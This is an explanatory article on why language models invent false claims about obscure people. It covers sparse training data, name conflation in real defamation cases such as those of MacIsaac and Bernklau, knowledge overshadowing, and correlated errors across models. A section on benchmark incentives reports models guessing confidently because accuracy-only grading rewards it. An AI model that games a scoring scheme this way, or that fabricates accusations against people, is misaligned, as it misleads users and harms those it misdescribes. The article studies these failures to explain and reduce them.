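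This is an argument against removing every duplicate from training data, which many developers try to do. But keeping duplicate pages about people without checking them first would be risky, since repetition would reinforce a false accusation just as much as an accurate biography.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in the training data. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, a commercial model, for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. For the other 81, the generated details matched the real ones more closely as the logarithm of the citation count increased (a correlation of 0.75). Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word.

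Niimi also reports that papers above the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.725 for the rest. This comparison is less convincing because it includes the 19 invented papers, which have no citations. If they all went into the low group, the real papers averaged about 1.24 in the high group and 1.16 in the low group, and most of the difference disappears. The correlation avoids this problem by leaving out the invented papers, but that means it can't show whether rarity makes a model invent a paper.

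Papers are also an imperfect substitute for people, because each citation repeats the same title and authors in much the same form, whereas two pages about Vrask may share only her name. Niimi's results make it plausible that models recall well-documented people better, but they don't show how many pages about a person a model would need.

### Why the next generation has the same gap

Newer models usually train on more text, but this may not reduce the share of people who are rarely mentioned. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural datasets, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Suppose one corpus contains a million birthday mentions, including 200,000 people whose birthdays appear only once, and its successor contains two million. Half of those people might gain a second mention. If the new text also adds 300,000 people whose birthdays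 appear once, there will be 400,000 such people, and their birthdays will still make up 20 percent of the mentions.

Some versions of the original bound weakened as data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala could rule this out only by adding an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Das and Srivastava ruled it out without that assumption, so more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still produces new statements.

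For an individual like Vrask, the next crawl will probably find the same staff list and minutes. Developers remove duplicates, so collecting those pages again doesn't add a second mention. A larger model may learn Vrask's employer more reliably from a single page, but no model can learn a birthday that nobody has published. The training data will contain more about her only if somebody writes something new.

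Web search does not remove the gap either. It can find information that the model did not retain from training or that is too recent for its training data, but not facts that aren't online. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with search must still either guess or abstain whenever the search gives no clear answer.

### Why models answer anyway

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in these cases, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, however unsure it is. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

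"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still rank below an answer with factual errors.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a developer wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), as the table shows. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score only if p is greater than t.

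| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 50% (lose 1) | t = 75% (lose 3) | t = 90% (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Their test of GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA shows the size of the incentive. Without scoring instructions, the model abstained on 63.2 percent of the questions, got 16.0 percent right and got 20.8 percent wrong. When the instructions gave credit only for correct answers and encouraged guessing, it abstained on 1.5 percent, got 21.8 percent right and got 76.7 percent wrong. It gave nearly ten more wrong answers for each extra right one, but would still rank higher on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy.

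It also means that the model's abstentions depended on its instructions as well as on what it had learned. With the same weights, it answered cautiously under some instructions and recklessly under others.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers helped in a further experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, GPT-5 scored an average of 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 improved from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four models had negative scores even when the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

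Kalai and colleagues then had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71 to 61 percent. When the questions stated how wrong answers would count, the same method improved the scores of all four models. Comparing answers would probably filter out a birthday for Vrask that changes each time, but not a default crime that the model attributes to her in both answers.

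These experiments show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those tests. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models under different grading schemes, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Developers also choose which scores to pursue, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is also hard to apply in practice, because ordinary users almost never state how confident they want an answer to be. Someone who types "Who is Ottoline Vrask?" gets whatever confidence threshold the developer has chosen.

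Models can invent facts even when they are allowed to abstain. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but judging by the averages he reports, only about 17 of the 100 records were completely correct.

### When a name looks familiar

To decline to answer when it should, a model needs some internal indication that it lacks information about a person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in small open models from Google and Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many simpler signals, called features, most of which are inactive at any given moment.

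The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features worked across all four categories, so they seem to track whether the model can recall facts about a name rather than anything specific to basketball or music.

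Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affected the answers by changing their strength. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent that feature, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature only slightly changed how often the model declined, but in one case doing so made it invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown.

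They also traced part of the mechanism to components in the later layers that normally retrieve facts by attending to the name. These components attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too. The features came from the pretrained model but still controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training apparently used a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining. If that is typical, each newly trained model has to learn the distinction again, and its developer has to reconnect it to abstention.

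The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested, which were still small by current standards. The features also did not make the model reliable when asked about its own knowledge. Gemma 2 2B was still more likely to answer "yes" than "no" when asked whether it was sure that it knew an unknown name.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline to answer are active by default, and that familiarity with a name suppresses them. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names during a question about an invented man, the model named a sport he supposedly played instead of declining. The researchers suspect that something similar happens on its own when a model recognises a name but can't recall the fact in question.

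A model is likely to refuse questions about someone it has no information on, and it can answer correctly about a celebrity. The risk of fabrication may be greatest for someone who appears on only a handful of pages or shares a name with a better-known person, because the name may seem familiar enough to suppress the refusal without giving the model any facts to retrieve. If so, the risk could at first increase as people write more about someone, and fall only later. Ferrando and colleagues' results can't settle this, because they discarded every name about which the model got exactly one fact right.

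## How do models attach one person's record to another?

Some false claims about a person are true of somebody else. If another Vrask embezzled harbour funds, a model that confuses her with Ottoline has a specific crime to attribute to Ottoline, and the next version probably will too. Name conflation, which means attributing one person's facts to another because their names or contexts are alike, therefore explains the exact recurrence of a claim better than thin evidence does.

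Models do this in at least three ways. A model may combine facts about two people who share a name. It may link someone to a crime because they reported on it, judged it or exposed it. Or a search system may retrieve pages about the wrong person, which the model then summarises as if they were all about the right one. These overlap, because a shared name is often why the search went wrong. The best-known cases all come from products that search the web.

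### A shared name, or half of one

In December 2025 Google's AI Overview, the model-generated summary above its search results, falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his 19 December concert, then apologised when it learned that the convictions were another man's.

As far as anyone has reported, Ashley MacIsaac and the man Google's AI Overview confused him with shared only a surname. CBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Wrongly Accused a Musician of Being a Sex Offender*, refers to a man in Atlantic Canada "with the same last name". Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* uses the same words, probably because both outlets drew on one Canadian Press interview with MacIsaac. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M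 over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) also mentions a Newfoundland man with the same surname. Only Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* is vaguer, referring to "a similar name".

News stories usually give a person's full name once and only the surname after that. Many search systems cut pages into short passages, so a passage from the middle of a court report might contain only "MacIsaac". Surnames can be ambiguous even within a single page. *Namesakes* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous names from Wikipedia and news, reports that an article about one person often mentions relatives with the same or a similar name, so annotators marked whether each mention referred to the article's subject. Google hasn't said what went wrong in MacIsaac's case, beyond a general statement that its features can "misinterpret web content or miss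 some context".

A trial might have revealed more. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million, alleging among other things that the AI Overview was defectively designed. But he discontinued the suit on 29 July, according to Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). The notice included no reason, and no court had tested his allegations.

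The names match more closely in the case of Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who runs a business as "The Aerospace Professor". He sued Microsoft in July 2023, alleging that its Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. *AI & Your Business* (2024), a survey by the law firm BCLP, quotes the Bing text from his complaint. The text starts with the right man and his business name. After the word "However", it gives the other man's prison sentence as if it were the veteran's, and it links to a Wikipedia page about the other man.

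If Battle quoted Bing accurately, every fact in Bing's text was true of somebody. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes the case as the merging of two unrelated documents, as distinct from complete hallucination. No judge has considered how the merging happened. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service.

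### When the reporter becomes the defendant

Martin Bernklau covered trials at the district court in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how his articles came across, and it falsely attributed to him the crimes of defendants he had written about. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* adds that the chatbot gave out his full address and telephone number. Copilot had apparently found the right man and attached other people's crimes to him, rather than confusing two people with the same name.

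Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Bernklau's articles were presumably in the training data, so the most probable words to follow his name are words about crime. Thorne did not test this explanation, and it accounts for the topic of the answers better than their details. In alugha's transcript of a television report, Bernklau reads out two of the false descriptions, one of a 54-year-old and one of a 37-year-old. These look more like they came from two separate court reports than from a general association with crime.

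German newspapers rarely print a defendant's full name, so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page. A model could then attach the reporter's name to the defendant, described only as "a 54-year-old man". Copilot combined an OpenAI model with Bing's search results, so it could have made this mistake while processing retrieved articles, or OpenAI's model could have learned the wrong link in training. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

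The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but Copilot produced them again three days later. Microsoft can hardly have trained a new model in that time, so the accusations returned because a correction to the product failed, not because a new model generation repeated them. By September 2024, Microsoft had Copilot answer questions about the case with a fixed reply that explained the error and cleared Bernklau.

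Heise online warns that the same thing could happen to lawyers and judges. It may have happened to Jimmy Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Keene alleges in a suit against Google that its AI falsely called him a convicted murderer serving a life sentence. In the series, he tries to get a confession from a suspected killer. The model may have confused him with the suspect, but nobody has shown that it did.

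The association doesn't have to involve a crime. A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) describes how an AI system falsely said he was married to a woman he had named in one of his columns. He blames the error on her name appearing close to the words "our wedding" in the text. That is a guess from one example, but it is easier to check than most because he knows which column was involved.

### Search results about someone else

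In July 2025 the American humorist Dave Barry searched for himself and found an AI Overview that falsely reported his death. PPC Land attributes the error to confusion with another Dave Barry, an activist from Dorchester, Massachusetts, who died in 2016. The answer still showed the humorist's photograph and mentioned his Pulitzer Prize. A search system had evidently collected material about both men, and the model combined it into one biography.

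But the AI Overview dated the death to November 2024, which is wrong for either man. The model may have taken the date from a third page or made it up. Conflation and ordinary fabrication can evidently occur in the same answer. TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* reports that Barry got a series of different answers, and only the later ones made the confusion with his namesake clear.

| Person | Product | What the false claim drew on | What the two had in common |
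|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley MacIsaac | Google AI Overview | A Newfoundland man's convictions | Surname |
| Jeffery Battle (alleged) | Bing | Jeffrey Leon Battle's sentence | Surname, nearly the first name |
| Martin Bernklau | Copilot | Several defendants' crimes | The same news articles |
| Dave Barry | Google AI Overview | An activist's death | Full name |

Retrieving pages about two people does no harm if the model keeps them apart. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested whether models can do this. The researchers started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list subjects that share a name, and collected documents about each subject. From these documents they generated questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", with the correct answer for each Michael Jordan. A complete reply must give all the answers and make clear which person each one is about.

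Leading models of the time often failed. Lee and colleagues sorted the incomplete replies into four types, including ambiguous answers, which don't make clear who is meant, and merged answers, which combine facts about different people. The models were given the relevant documents, so a lack of information can't explain the merging. Newer models are probably better at this, but the errors about Barry and MacIsaac came more than a year after the test.

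### What happens to a name inside a model

A model can also mix people up without being given any documents. Before it processes a question, software splits the text into tokens. A common first name is often a single token, while "Vrask" might become "V", "ras" and "k". Each token is converted to a list of numbers, which is the same whichever Vrask the user means.

The model passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between words, so the numbers for "Vrask" gradually pick up information from the nearby words "surveyor" and "Pell Harbour". The result represents a particular person in context, and later layers use it to retrieve facts such as the person's employer. If the context is missing or too weak, the representation may be closer to that of another Vrask, and the model will retrieve facts about her instead, especially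 if the surname is familiar enough to suppress a refusal.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of context by scoring how well the internal numbers at each layer of a model separated mentions of different things with the same name, with 1 as the best possible score. In Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, the score was 0.38 at the start, where the country of Georgia and the US state were mixed together. By the eighth layer the two were clearly separate, and the score was 0.87. Every model tested scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at its best layer.

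Context clearly helps a model a lot in telling apart two things that share a name. However, the example uses two very well-documented places, and a model has far less text from which to learn that there are two Vrasks. Even if the model separates them well internally, it may not retrieve the right facts.

### Why the better-documented person tends to win

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how models combine separate true facts into a false one. A question usually contains several conditions that the answer has to meet. For example, "What did the surveyor Ottoline Vrask do in 2019?" specifies a profession, a first name, a surname and a year. Knowledge overshadowing occurs when some conditions dominate the others, so the model answers as if the weaker ones were not there.

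Zhang and colleagues found this in pretrained and fine-tuned models of many sizes and from several families. It occurs even if every sentence in the training text is true. They traced part of it to imbalance in the training data and interpret it as over-generalisation, meaning that the model applies a common pattern to cases where it doesn't hold.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the hallucination rate rises linearly with the logarithm of how much more popular one piece of knowledge is than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model confuses two people 20 percent of the time when one has ten times as much coverage as the other, and 30 percent of the time when one has 100 times as much. At 1,000 times, it should confuse them about 40 percent of the time. The rate rises fastest while the gap in coverage is small, so even a namesake who is only moderately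 better known could cause errors.

The rate also rises with the logarithm of model size, even though larger models generally make fewer factual errors. A bigger successor therefore won't necessarily fix an overshadowed fact. The explanation in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* is a hypothesis, but the models' ability to generalise rose with popularity in much the same way as their errors did, which gives it some support.

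*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the cause of overshadowing in a model's attention heads. It traces the routes that information about each fact takes through the model and describes overshadowing as a competition between those routes. It proposes reducing overshadowing by adjusting the number of connections involved.

These experiments are about facts in general, so applying them to namesakes is an inference. It is a reasonable one for Vrask, whose two pages would be outnumbered by thousands about a notorious embezzler. It doesn't fit MacIsaac, a famous fiddler, or Barry, a famous humorist. Both are almost certainly better documented than the men whose records were attached to them, so overshadowing should have prevented the errors. A better explanation is that a search system retrieved the wrong page, since one bad page can be enough to make a summary wrong no matter how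 many good ones exist elsewhere.

An obscure person with a notorious namesake is exposed to both problems. The model's training favours the namesake, and so may the search results.

### How much a town or a profession helps

Context should help a model tell two people apart to the extent that it is true of only one of them. Suppose the two pages about Ottoline Vrask both describe her as a surveyor in Pell Harbour. Odette Vrask, also fictional, is a treasurer who embezzled harbour funds in the same town. She appears on 2,000 pages, ten of which happen to mention a surveyor. The table shows how many pages match different sets of words.

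| Words in the question | Pages about Ottoline | Pages about Odette | Ottoline's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vrask | 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Vrask, Pell Harbour | 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Vrask, surveyor | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Ottoline Vrask, surveyor | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The town doesn't help distinguish the two women because both live in it. Something similar may have happened to Bernklau, who did type in his town. He reported on the local court, so many of the defendants came from the same area, and "Tübingen" matched the stories about them as well as it matched him.

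A model that matched these proportions would get the last question right every time. A real model may do worse because of overshadowing, since it can give too little weight to "Ottoline" and "surveyor" and answer as if the question were only about a Vrask. Adding details therefore helps less than the table suggests, and no known study has measured how much less for people who share a name.

A developer can try to make the model give more weight to the neglected words. One method hides parts of the question and compares the model's predictions with and without them, which shows whether the model was using those parts. Zhang and colleagues used overshadowed conditions to predict hallucinations before the model answered, with an F1 score of up to 82 percent. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of hallucinations caught.) Changing how the model picked its words, without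 retraining it, then reduced hallucination by between 11.2 and 39.4 percent, depending on the model and dataset, so most of the errors remained.

Context about a person doesn't help if the model has already used it to identify the right one. The Bing text in Battle's complaint included his business name, the AI Overview about Barry included his Pulitzer Prize, and Copilot had Bernklau's address. All three systems had enough information to identify the right person but still added the wrong record. To prevent this, a system would have to check each claim separately against its source, including whether the page is about the same person and whether the person it names is the defendant or the author.

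### Why a new model may repeat the mistake

The web has about 2,000 pages on Odette and two on Ottoline, so a new crawl will find them in roughly the same proportions. Removing duplicates narrows the gap if most of Odette's pages are copies of one agency report, but not if journalists wrote them separately. The new model is then trained on the same imbalance, and if it confuses the two women, it will probably attribute the same crime to Ottoline as the earlier model did, because Odette committed only one.

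There may also be no false page to correct. Bernklau's articles and the Wikipedia page about the other Battle were presumably accurate, so an ordinary correction to a source page wouldn't help. A better model could learn what a byline is, so Thorne goes too far in concluding that the only permanent fix for Bernklau would be to remove his name from his own articles.

This is still a prediction, because none of these cases documents the same conflation in two successive model generations. The MacIsaac case may be evidence against it. When National Post checked in May 2026, AI Overviews about him described the false claim as an error that Google had removed. A search for the Newfoundland man's offences brought up a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician.

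Publicity probably helped. Dozens of articles now explain that MacIsaac and the other man are different people, and both search systems and future models can learn from that coverage. People who aren't well known don't get such articles. MacIsaac told National Post that the bigger question was whether Google had prevented the same thing from happening to "Joe Smith or whoever else".

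## Why do different models make the same mistakes?

A newly trained model can repeat its predecessor's false claim about someone even if the developer copied nothing from the old model. Models from rival companies also make some of the same mistakes. These are called correlated errors, meaning that two models share them more often than they would by chance. Researchers have mostly measured them between models from different developers, but the results also suggest how often to expect the same errors from two generations that one developer trained separately.

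### Tests with a fixed set of answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers three sets of answers. The first is from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second is from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

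Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. They agreed 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models agreed 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance. Résumé ratings have no wrong options to match, so the researchers compared how far each model's rating was from the human one, and found that these gaps were also strongly correlated between models.

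When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, having the same architecture (the basic design of the network) added another 7.6 points. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the company. More accurate models make fewer errors, but when two of them miss the same question, their wrong answers are more likely to match. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60 percent of the questions they both miss, and this rises to about 74 percent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

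These factors explain only 34 to 62 percent of the variation between pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Faulty test questions may partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on a harder version of the same test and also found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than they would by chance. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Accurate models miss few sound questions, so faulty ones probably make up a larger share of their errors and raise their measured agreement. Still, Bradley considers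 such questions exceptional, so they are unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

The list of options can itself produce agreement. When Bradley deleted the question and asked GPT-4o to choose from the answers alone, it often still strongly preferred one of them. An earlier paper, *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), found agreement even on questions about made-up concepts. Thirteen models from four families wrote these multiple-choice questions, in 17 subjects, and marked one of four options as correct. The same models then answered all the questions in new sessions. Random guesses would match the marked option 25 percent of the time, but the models matched it 54 percent of the time on average, and more often on questions from their own family. When the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the concept, the rate rose to 86 percent, although the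 answering model never saw the paragraph.

The marked option was often the longest, especially in the questions based on a paragraph, but always choosing the longest would not produce such high scores. The researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess the answers. Even large models from before ChatGPT could not do it either. Recent models evidently pick up cues in each other's writing that people mostly miss.

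However, picking another model's invention from four options is much easier than inventing the same thing independently, so the result is most relevant to leading questions. If a user asks two assistants whether Ottoline Vrask committed arson, fraud, theft or embezzlement, both may well pick the same crime, though she committed none of them.

Agreement can look even stronger on yes-or-no questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. But this measure can exaggerate agreement, because both errors include the same outcome. Two forecasters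 who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistaken belief. A more informative result is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Questions with thousands of possible false answers

If someone asks whether Vrask has a criminal record, two models that are both wrong must agree, because "yes" is the only wrong answer. If they choose at random among nine crimes, they will agree 11 percent of the time, and if they choose at random among 1,000 false biographies, they will agree 0.1 percent of the time. The high rates of agreement on multiple-choice tests therefore don't carry over to biographies. Kim and colleagues leave open-ended text for future work.

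Two models can fail on the same question without giving the same false answer. *HalluScore* (2026) reports an overlap of about 66 percent in the questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated. Models with this much overlap could still invent a different husband for Vrask every time, which would be renewed fabrication rather than exact recurrence.

The best open-ended data come from software, because a researcher can easily check whether a name exists. Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from four companies the same 40,000 or so programming tasks and collected 2,282 invented names. Of these, 104, or under 5 percent, came from all five models. On average, two models shared 22 percent of the names that either invented. Churilov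 also cites a study of 16 older models in which 81 percent of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

Models from the same developer did not necessarily invent the same claims. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of 17.6 percent, the second lowest of the ten pairs. The highest overlap, 34 percent, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

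Agreement also depends on what the models are inventing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, found that 55 percent of errors about modules appeared in more than one model's output, compared with only 25 percent of other errors. A package name is short and usually made from standard parts, so different models are probably more likely to invent the same name than the same life story. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, three models gave three different false titles for the same dissertation, which fits this pattern but is only one case.

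Two false biographies of Vrask should be more alike than biographies of two different surveyors before anyone reads much into the resemblance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar issue with a claim that models give strikingly similar answers to creative prompts. The original researchers had used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, which makes almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they left open whether the larger claim is true.

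### When models agree because they are right

When models agree, they are often right. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5 percent matched a real publication, compared with 87.4 percent of those that two models gave and 95.6 percent of those that three or more gave. Another passage in the paper gives 91.8 percent for three. Some of the unmatched titles may also be real, since a web search found 8 of a sample of 75 supposedly false references.

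This doesn't contradict the multiple-choice results. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Naser measured how often an answer is right when models agree on it, which depends heavily on how often the models know the answer.

Suppose two models give the same answer 80 percent of the time when both know the truth, and 1 percent of the time when both guess wrongly. If they know the truth about half of the questions and guess on the rest, about 99 percent of their shared answers will be true. If they know it for only 1 percent of the questions, about 45 percent will be true. If they are asked which crime Vrask committed, none of their shared answers will be true. The real papers that Naser's models named were mostly famous, with a median between 359 and 1,133 citations depending on the model. Three assistants making the same accusation against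 an obscure person is therefore weaker evidence than three giving the same reference to a famous paper.

Naser also compared two newer models with their predecessors. The table shows the share of references that failed a strict check and the share that failed a looser check, which also accepted titles that closely resembled a real publication.

| Older and newer model | Failed strict check | Failed looser check |
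|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini | 45.3% → 11.4% | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% → 56.8% | 19.2% → 22.8% |

On both checks, OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one and Anthropic's did worse, but OpenAI's improvement was 34 percentage points on the stricter check and only 7 on the looser one. All the models in the audit were small or mid-range and had no web search, so the rates don't describe the best current assistants.

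Naser does not report whether the newer models repeated their predecessors' invented references. The closest evidence is the overlap in all titles, real and invented. When Claude Haiku 4.5 is compared with any other model in the audit, including its predecessor, at most 13 percent of the titles that either model produced were produced by both. Most shared titles were real, so the overlap in invented ones was probably even smaller. However, Haiku 4.5 was unusual in having the least overlap with the other models.

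### A false phrase in shared training data

Two models may produce the same falsehood because both trained on a text that contains it. The clearest known case concerns a phrase, not a person. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". The term appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

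Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers and examined how each model continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in later models from two companies, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the most likely source of the error was Common Crawl.

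Size may explain part of the difference, because GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 and larger models memorise more text. Snippets of the original papers also make the phrase easy to recall. The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but it doesn't show how often they would use it in an ordinary answer about microscopes.

A newspaper's false accusation could persist in the same way if many sites copied it. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for the phrase would also remove articles that explain the mistake. A filter for the accusation would likewise remove its corrections.

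A false page that appears only once in the training data may not affect every model in the same way. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained small models from three families on the same million passages, with no duplicates, and tested which passages each model could continue word for word. The three families had no memorised passages in common. But within one family, a slightly larger model memorised 96 percent of the passages that a smaller one had memorised.

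If large models behave similarly, two generations of one company's model could both retain something from the same page about Vrask, provided the company kept much the same design, while a rival's model retained nothing from it. That is uncertain, because continuing a passage exactly for 50 tokens is much harder than retaining the claim that someone once paid a fine.

### Similar guesses from similar data

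Two models can also produce the same falsehood when it appears in neither model's training text. Of the 104 package names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 differ from a real name by one character. Churilov suggests that models may extend real naming conventions to cases where they don't apply. The models could also have learned some of the names from tutorials that refer to a package incorrectly, and his data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

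Spiro found weak evidence that models absorb mistaken assumptions from people. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters' errors already varied by topic in a similar way to the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, but this comparison covers only five topics.

If common assumptions explain much of the agreement between models, a newer model trained on similar text could repeat a default accusation against Vrask, such as embezzlement, but change every other detail, including the court and the year.

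### Training on an earlier model's output

A model can also learn falsehoods from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The simplest method is to train the student on text the teacher wrote. The student can instead learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word. In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every word.

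False claims may pass from one generation of models to the next through synthetic data, since OpenAI used data from several GPT-5 models to train GPT-6 Astra. They may also pass between rival companies' models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had to identify the authors of texts. It attributed nearly everything by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4.7 to GPT. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, which makes GLM, and other companies distilled its models. But a shared style does not show that the models make the same false claims about people.

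In the experiment closest to this question, reported in *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), Seo and Lim had four larger models choose the most likely child of each of 1,500 real parents from lists of names. They then trained small student models on the choices, right or wrong. With their answers matched to a fixed list of names, the students reproduced more than 97 percent of the choices on average. When only 54 percent of the choices were correct, about 53 percent of the students' answers were. When Seo and Lim replaced the larger models' choices with random ones, of which 14 percent were correct, the student's accuracy was also about 14 percent.

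The students evidently learned false family relationships as readily as true ones. But the conditions made this easy, since the training data repeated each pair several times and the test used the same questions. By contrast, a developer's training text might mention a false claim about someone once among trillions of words.

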